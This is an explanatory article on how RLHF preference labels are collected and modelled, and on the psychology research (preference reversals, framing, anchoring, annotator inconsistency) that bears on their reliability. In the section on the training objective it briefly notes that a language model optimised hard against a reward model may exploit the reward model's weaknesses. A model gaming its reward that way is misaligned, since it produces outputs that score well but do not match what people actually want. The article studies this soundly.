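# Psychology in the Collection of Human Preferences for AI Training

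## How human choices become a training signal

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human opinion. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The company uses many thousands of these choices to build a statistical model of what people like, then trains the assistant towards answers that the model scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Psychologists have studied for about a century how people compare things and how easily their judgments shift. Their findings bear on how developers should word the task, prepare the people who do it, and interpret the results.

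Language models need feedback because pre-training teaches them only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result a "document generator". Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call all of this further training post-training, and RLHF is one part of it.

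The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when it was used for tasks that did not involve language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training software agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can neither demonstrate it nor write a rule that rewards it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. They took three to five seconds per pair, and most of the tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of this work. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than numerical scores.

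### One label, from the screen to the model

In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) follow one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator (the person who judges) preferred GPT-4's reply, and that choice is one preference label. The label would be the same whether the annotator knew that Zuma had left office, liked the caution, or assumed the longer reply was better informed.

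In practice, annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one answer rather than just choosing it. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work that had no option for a tie. Anthropic, like other developers, reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training, so the strength of the preference was lost. Lambert also points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less bad one.

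Developers then train a reward model. They take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts tokens, and attach a small layer that outputs a single number. They feed it the prompt with each answer in turn and adjust its parameters so that the Ramaphosa reply scores higher than the Zuma reply. One label changes the scores very little, but the same parameters score every answer to every prompt, so with enough labels the reward model can score answers that no annotator has read. A modest amount of human work can therefore guide a very large amount of training.

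In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point:

objective = average score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The constant τ sets how heavily the language model is penalised for drifting from its starting point. Liu and colleagues warn that without a penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The reward model's scores are estimates of what annotators would say, and optimising hard for high scores leads the language model to outputs where those estimates are wrong.

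Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined these steps at OpenAI in a system called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the team used to teach GPT-3 what a helpful reply looks like, with about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked outputs to train the reward model, whose training set held 33,000 prompts. (Ranking four answers gives six pairwise preferences, more than a single choice would.) Annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, although both had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

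These headline results rely on the same kind of human judgment used in training, so they would not reveal an error common to all raters. Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which rules out a quirk of the original labellers, but both groups could still share a bias. The paper also provides more independent evidence from tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The paper acknowledges that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

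### The choice formula

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably choices follow the difference in score. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the higher-scoring answer.

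Suppose A scores one point more than B. With β = 1, the formula gives the annotator a 73% chance of choosing A. With β = 0.2, the chance is 55%, which is close to random, and it would reach 73% only if the gap were five points.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, which for a single label is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

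In the example with β = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A, as expected, and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. The slope of the loss determines how much a label changes the two scores. For a surprising choice of B, the slope has a magnitude of 0.73 at β = 1 and only 0.11 at β = 0.2. β therefore also controls how much a label affects training, so a developer who believes that an annotator was guessing can lower it.

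The predicted probabilities depend only on differences in score. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no probability, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Dividing β by five and multiplying all scores by five also leaves every prediction unchanged, so the standard formula omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone. β becomes informative when it varies between annotators, as in several models that Liu and colleagues review, or from label to label.

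The formula is much older than machine learning. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces the family of models to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 and the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

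Christiano and colleagues also had to amend the formula. Under the plain formula, mistakes vanish as the gap between the clips widens. With a gap of five points and β = 1, the annotator errs less than 1% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator responds at random, because real people misread and press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. This caps the probability of choosing the better clip at 95%. The amendment brought some psychology into the reward model, but crudely, since it applies the same rate of carelessness to every person and every pair.

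### What the formula takes for granted

Fitting the standard formula means assuming that each answer to a given prompt has one underlying score. The formula has no term for the wording of the question, the order of the answers on the screen or the other alternatives on offer, so none of these should affect the choice. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) identify the more basic assumptions that preferences exist at all and that they can be measured as quantities. They add that reinforcement learning was developed with fixed rewards, whereas human preferences change over time. People may also form a preference only while they are answering, in which case there was no existing score to recover.

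A single score per answer also forces choices into a consistent order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps between their scores add up, so A must beat C 88% of the time. The formula therefore rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Yet according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people do produce cycles when different qualities dominate different comparisons. For example, accuracy might decide the first pair, tone the second and length the third.

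*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one set of conditions under which annotators' errors produce the formula. Each annotator judges an answer's true value with a personal bias and always picks the answer that seems better. The difference between the biases on the two answers varies randomly from case to case, following a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. On this reading, 73% is the share of annotators who prefer A, and each of them would give the same verdict every time. The randomness could also lie within each annotator, who would then choose A 73% of the time. The equation is the same in both cases, and a dataset with one label per pair is not enough to tell which is right.

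On either reading, the errors must be centred on zero so that they average out as labels accumulate. A bias that all annotators share remains however many labels are collected. If every annotator adds half a point to the longer answer, a million labels will give a precise estimate of the wrong gap, and the last training step will then reward length. Disagreement between annotators is a separate problem, because the standard model treats them as interchangeable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot be used to identify the mixture of preferences that produced them. That requires rankings of three or more answers.

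Even so, InstructGPT worked, and Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. But its accuracy depends on how people actually choose.

### Where human labels still matter

Developers have found ways to shorten the pipeline or take people out of parts of it. Direct preference optimisation, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the labels directly, making chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less so relative to the starting model. The choice formula survives inside it. The difference in score between two answers becomes a constant times the difference in how far training has raised the log-probability of each, and everything assumed about annotators carries over. (Papers on the method usually write β for that constant, the τ of the drift penalty. It has nothing to do with the reliability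 of annotators.)

With AI feedback, a language model replaces the annotator and picks the better answer, often using written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. "Verifiable rewards" replace the preference with the result of an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution.

Checkable rewards now get much of the attention in post-training, but they only work for tasks whose outputs can be verified. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe that reliable verifiers are hard to build for many realistic language tasks, and they see a growing reliance on human feedback for that reason. Lambert similarly holds that human preferences mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

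The case for human labels is less clear-cut when the alternative is AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Some early studies found that AI labels could replace human ones entirely, especially in tests of chat. Later work, by his account, favours having people label the hard cases and models label the rest. He expects that human data will never disappear, and reports that companies regard it as a competitive advantage. He concedes, though, that nobody has studied the right balance across a broad range of tasks. Outsiders also don't know what mix of human and AI labels was used to train the latest models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, and criticises how little they disclose.

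Human labels also provide the standard for measuring bias in AI labels, so even a pipeline that mostly uses cheaper AI labels needs some human ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the bias of an AI judge as any departure of its choice probabilities from those of people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. This seems to understate the bias in human labels. His own chapter on preference data lists habits that human labels can pass on to models, including a preference for long answers, for certain formatting and for whatever comes at the beginning of a reply.

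If the human judgments used as the standard are systematically biased, collecting more labels will not correct the bias, and an AI judge tuned to agree with people will reproduce it. The next question is what happens when people do not choose as the formula predicts.

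## What psychology found about stated preferences

The choice formula treats a preference as something a person has before anyone asks. Economists made the same assumption long before AI developers did. In utility theory, their standard account of rational choice, a person who prefers one gamble to another should also put a higher price on it, because a single underlying value determines both responses. Psychologists tested this by asking people about the same options in two ways and checking whether the answers agreed.

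### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) used pairs of bets with almost the same expected value (the average result over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

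safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In every pair where they had picked the safe bet, 127 of them (73%) asked more for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, in which a person prefers A under one way of asking and B under another. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it.

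Carelessness cannot explain such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would happen if everyone had one true preference but sometimes made mistakes, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet. To fit the data, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it never exceeds 0.25. It reaches that maximum at p = 0.5, which predicts equal numbers of reversals in both directions, but 42.5% of the responses were reversals towards the long shot and 3.1% towards the safe bet. The students also reported feeling as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

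Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the pattern to the tasks. The prize, like the price, is an amount of money, so people setting a price start from $16 and adjust downwards, usually too little. On average the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below theirs. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people can compare the odds and losses directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but not choices, while the difference between the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

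The effect persisted with real stakes. In a third experiment, 14 men answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that casino patrons in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences, including for bets that lose money on average.

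### The same facts in different words

Wording alone can also reverse a preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

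Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so the shift in people's choices is a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid a loss. They saw the same shift among university faculty and physicians.

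*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) argues that many framing effects, which many psychologists take as a sign of irrationality, are reasonable inferences from a speaker's choice of words. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and more likely to report a treatment's survival rate if the treatment saves more patients than the usual one. So a listener who hears "90% survival" has reason to think better of the treatment than one who hears "10% mortality". The paper cites experiments in which blocking such inferences weakened the framing effect. Its evidence concerns descriptions of a single quality, such as a survival rate, more than gambles like the disease problem, but it suggests that people who write questions for others convey opinions through their wording, whether they mean to or not.

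### Seeing one option or several

The alternatives people see also change what they value. In Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), 116 students imagined that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw both of the dictionaries below, others saw only one, and all said how much they would pay. The average prices come from Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning.

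| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap between the dictionaries seen alone could have been chance, but the change in the gap between the two conditions was too large for that. Hsee explains that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the condition of its cover. When they see both, the difference in entries becomes obvious and outweighs the tear.

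If that is right, giving people the missing standard should remove the reversal. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a test with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion. The other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion, which means worse sound. People who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc machine ($256 against $212), while people who saw both offered more for the clearer one ($228 against $204). Other participants also learned that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one machine ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186).

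McKenzie and colleagues accept that these results are real but doubt that preferences reverse at all. They argue that people treat the options they see as a sample of what is available. Sher and McKenzie tested this with two job candidates, one with better grades and one with more experience of an unfamiliar programming language. They asked people who had seen one or both candidates to estimate how much experience applicants typically had, then gave these estimates to new participants, who each judged a single candidate. The new participants' salary offers reproduced the original reversal. Both accounts imply that people judge an isolated item better if they know the range it comes from, but they differ on side-by-side comparison, which McKenzie and colleagues think helps only if the items shown are typical of that range and misleads otherwise.

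A third option can change the choice between the first two. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes another option more popular by turning it into the middle choice. The choice formula cannot produce either result. With three options, it gives each a share of choices proportional to the exponential of its score. If A and B each have 50% and a decoy takes 4%, the formula leaves A and B with 48% each. The attraction effect raises A's share above 50%, which the formula does not allow.

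Inference may also explain part of the attraction and compromise effects. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study by Prelec and colleagues (1997) that asked people how good each product was relative to the market, and a week later had them choose. Their earlier answers predicted most of both effects, though the actual effects were somewhat larger.

Inference can even produce the cycles that the choice formula rules out. Müller-Trede and colleagues (2015), whose work McKenzie and colleagues also review, invented three sound systems with meaningless attributes:

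| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A beats B on two attributes out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Someone who knows nothing about the attributes and simply counts wins will go round in a circle. To separate real cycles from changes of mind, the researchers used a condition called the triangle inequality. If a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, even one that changes over time and regardless of which pair is on show, then

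P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

A perfect cycle gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A third of the participants exceeded the limit by a statistically significant margin, and more than half did so in a second task where some attribute values were missing.

### Answers without opinions behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Converse looked at a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The answers about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business looked as if a minority held a fixed view and everyone else answered at random. If people had been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart, but they agreed about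 equally.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions would make the answers of people with real opinions look just as unstable. The dispute matters in practice because the remedy is to let people say they have no view if Converse is right, but to write better questions if Achen is.

People can also lose track of a choice they made seconds earlier. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Even on a generous count, participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Those who missed the swap often gave fluent reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes pointing to features that only the rejected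 face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. The finding shows that a convincing explanation of a choice is weak evidence of what caused it.

### Constructed or discovered

Paul Slovic, who had helped design the betting experiments, argued in 1995 that findings like these had a common cause. People often have no ready-made preference to report, so they form a "constructed preference" while answering, based on whatever considerations are salient. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had already described how this might happen. People have several strategies for deciding, such as weighing every attribute, going by the most important one, or eliminating options that fail some minimum standard. They switch between strategies to save effort, and the layout of the task affects which strategy is easiest.

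McKenzie and colleagues point out that a preference can be constructed on the spot and still be consistent. A person without a stored opinion of every possible object may never contradict themselves if they work out each answer sensibly. In the researchers' view, what matters is whether people update their beliefs and preferences reasonably based on what they learn from the situation.

The economist Charles Plott took the opposite position in 1996 with his discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. On this view, answers from a short laboratory session are first guesses, and anomalies should fade with experience. Plott had himself seen an anomaly persist in 1979, when he and David Grether repeated the betting experiment with payments and other controls meant to eliminate the reversal.

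Showing people what their answers could cost them is more effective. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the men from their third experiment and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about a "money pump", a series of trades that would drain their winnings, and two refused to change anything. In one transcribed interview, a student had valued a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, yet would always rather play the safe bet. He would therefore pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet and sell that back for 401, ending up with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem immediately. He could have resolved it by pricing the long shot below 400, but he said he would be doing that "just to make myself look rational", and he insisted that he would be happier playing the safe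 bet.

In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran such trades for real, and reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. That supports Plott's prediction. But the student's remark suggests that people may instead learn from losses to give consistent answers, without revealing any preference they already had. Consistent answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

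### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that consistent answers can develop from a meaningless starting point. They offered six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, to 55 business students. Each student first wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay for it. These answers could lead to a real sale, depending on a random draw.

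The number worked as an anchor, an irrelevant figure that pulls later estimates towards it. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although the students had little idea what the products were worth to them in dollars, they knew which product in each pair was better. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one.

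Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one, and their number ends in 25. Because $25 falls within both ranges, they could say yes or no to either wine at that price. If they happen to say yes to the average wine, they must also value the rare one at more than $25, and their later prices have to be consistent with both answers. The first answer is largely arbitrary, but an observer who saw only the later ones would find an orderly set of preferences. Ariely and colleagues therefore warn that consistent choices may show only that people remember their earlier ones.

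Ariely and colleagues tested whether experience would weaken the anchor's effect. After hearing a 30-second high-pitched scream, one group of students considered whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and another considered doing so for 50 cents. A third group saw no figure. In nine rounds with real noise and real money, all the students then stated the payment they would need to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 and the group with no anchor for 44. The researchers report that repeated exposure did not reduce the effect. This counts against Plott's hypothesis, although nine rounds in 25 minutes gave the students little experience.

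### What survived replication

Most of the original experiments used small groups of students at American universities, so it matters whether later studies replicated the results. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated 13 findings with more than 6,000 participants across 36 samples. It replicated the framing effect from the disease problem, at roughly half the original size. Its four tests of anchoring, all on factual estimates such as the height of Mount Everest, found larger effects than the original experiments had.

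The second Many Labs project, in 2018, repeated an experiment on separate evaluation from the same line of work as the dictionaries. People who saw only one gift thought the giver of an expensive scarf was more generous than the giver of a cheap coat, although the coat cost more. The effect was at least as large as in the original experiment. Similarly, in Hsee (1998), people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of crockery above a set that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately.

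The evidence that anchors affect prices is weaker than the evidence that they affect factual estimates. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, they found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. *Coherent Arbitrariness* is therefore better evidence that stated prices can be arbitrary than it is of how far an anchor usually moves them.

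The attraction effect depends on how the options are presented. In 2014, separate studies by Shane Frederick and colleagues and by Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found the effect when products appeared as rows of numbers, but rarely when people saw pictures or read descriptions. It is therefore doubtful whether the effect extends to judgments of text.

### Comparing instead of rating

The wine and keyboard results support asking people to compare items. Students whose prices differed by a factor of three still agreed on the order, so asking about order avoids the arbitrary part of their answers. Ratings of single items have another weakness. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate, from 0 to 10, a university applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Students who didn't know the exam's range gave an average rating of 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. Students who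 knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave averages of 3.0 and 8.3. Without a standard, raters barely distinguished the worst possible score from the best. A comparison provides a standard, but in this study telling raters the range did too.

The betting experiments weaken the case for this advice, because choosing also distorts the preferences people express. People gave more weight to the odds and possible losses when they chose between bets, and more to the prize when they named a price. We can't tell from the data which response, if either, is the true preference. Replacing ratings with comparisons removes the influence of the rating scale but introduces whatever influences choices.

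The comparisons that stayed stable were also easy, since almost anyone would rank a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. The two bets, however, had nearly the same expected value, and each was better in a different respect. Comparisons are least dependable in cases like this, when the choice depends on how much weight each quality gets. Two competent answers to the same request often differ in this way, with one more thorough and the other easier to read.

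A side-by-side comparison also differs from later use, when people have only the option they chose, such as the one dictionary a buyer takes home. In that experiment the comparison probably helped, since the number of entries matters more than the cover. But a comparison can draw attention to a difference that nobody would notice or mind if they saw only one option.

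## How consistent annotators are

Testing whether annotators would repeat their choices requires asking the same person twice, which AI developers rarely do. The few direct tests suggest that people usually make the same choice again, but less reliably when the choice was close.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 cases (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the clear preferences.

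These figures give a rough idea of how much randomness lies within each person. Suppose someone favours one answer and picks it with probability q each time, independently of their earlier choice. The two choices then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If we ignore ties, 68% agreement corresponds to q = 0.8, or a score gap of about 1.4 in the choice formula with β = 1. So at least some of the randomness in the formula comes from people contradicting themselves, not only from people disagreeing with each other. But with 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least ten percentage points.

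People are more consistent at some tasks that don't involve saying which answer they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. No repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. Yet different annotators agreed only weakly about overall similarity (0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so annotators can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. By contrast, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.97 between the ratings of nine annotators.

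### Having no opinion or an unsettled one

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out why annotators' answers are unstable before combining them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, but they are more concerned about value-laden questions, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. They sort labels into four types.

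| Type | What the annotator did | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answered without having an opinion | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Formed a view from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstood the task or did not read the answer | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reported a real view, though perhaps a loosely formed one | Train on it |

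To tell these apart, the researchers propose checking whether a person gives the same answer at different times, with different wording and in a different order, and whether their answers to related questions are consistent. They score the first three checks by the share of repeated answers that match, or that fall within about 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale. They treat answers that change over time as a sign of a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording as a sign of a constructed preference. None of the checks would detect that two annotators mean different things by "helpful" if each applies their own meaning consistently.

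In practice, Ghafouri and colleagues relied heavily on the content of the replies to explain inconsistent ratings. They looked for cases where one person had rated the same reply more than once in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies during live conversations with 21 models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain it. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Someone else gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the question, and the researchers attributed this to careless reading.

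The researchers classified 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model. They labeled 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning the ratings had no opinion behind them, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose only PRISM ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so people who gave the same score twice were excluded. As they acknowledge, the sample therefore cannot show how common non-attitudes are. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, which is unsurprising because content was one of the criteria.

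The same reply can also deserve different scores in different conversations. "You're welcome! I'm happy I could help" is a better reply after good advice than after bad advice. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but did not report whether they matched the earlier conversation or how much time passed between ratings.

### What the inconsistency rates count

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In the *PluriHarms* (2026) dataset, where people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

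Both rates include differences that may be reasonable. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts matched but the replies differed, and people are supposed to score different replies on their merits. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt worse in four of these pairs. In one of the four, for example, one prompt asked how a school records pupils' grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about them. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings gave the worse prompt the higher score, as the researchers thought people should. Their stricter count excludes these and gives 78 inconsistent pairs out of 673 (11.6%).

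The PRISM figures also conflict. The researchers report an average gap of 23.7 points across all pairs. If four-fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average almost 60, yet the 44 classified cases average 35. An appendix gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs, without explaining the difference. If the larger set pairs different replies to the same prompt, it mostly shows that people like some replies more than others. The researchers also state that a typical PRISM annotator contradicts themselves on more than half of similar prompts. That claim has the same problem, because its figure of 56.4% is close to the larger set's rate.

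The cleanest evidence comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent.

| Topic | Average harm rating of each version | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Tampering with a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 71% of ratings stayed within 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

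The averages matter more for training than this example. People changed their ratings of the app prompts in both directions, so the changes cancelled out. The changes on the reactor prompts did not cancel out, and the average fell by 15 points. Wording alone may have caused the drop, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, but the prompts may also have differed in meaning. "Maximise power output" sounds more like an engineer's goal than "ignoring alarms" does, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

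### Whether consistent raters see more harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent annotators lean towards leniency, a bias that more labels would not remove. They base this on a measure called the inconsistency ratio. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

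A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

People might look consistent simply because they rate everything near the top of the scale. The ratio partly corrects for this by comparing people with themselves. Someone who rates everything between 95 and 100 has little variance in both the numerator and the denominator. But the limit at 100 can still distort the result. If two annotators agree on the order of ten prompts, but the stricter one scores each prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum, then the stricter one gives 100 to every prompt the other scores at 70 or above.

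| | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Five prompts in a harmful theme | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Five mostly harmless prompts | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Variance within the harmful theme | 200 | 16 |
| Variance across all ten prompts | 1,100 | 684 |
| Inconsistency ratio for the harmful theme | 0.18 | 0.02 |

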